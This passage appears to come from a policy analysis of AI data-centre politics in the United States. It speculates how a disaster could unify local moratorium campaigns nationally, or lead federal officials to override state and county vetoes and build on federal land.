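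A disaster could also turn separate local campaigns into a single national one. Opposition is already bipartisan, since the candidates who wanted a pause were split about evenly between the parties, but most campaigns are about a particular site. Deaths in one state could give people in every other state the same reason to object. State governments could then extend pauses that would otherwise expire, and Congress might have the votes to override a veto. This would remove the limits that have kept local moratoria from doing much damage, although the effect on training would take a year or more to appear.

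The federal government might instead respond by weakening local vetoes. If officials decided after a disaster that the United States had to develop safer AI before China did, they would have a security argument for overriding states, stronger than the economic argument behind the Department of Energy's proposal. They could also build data centres on federal land or military bases, where county zoning rules have much less force.
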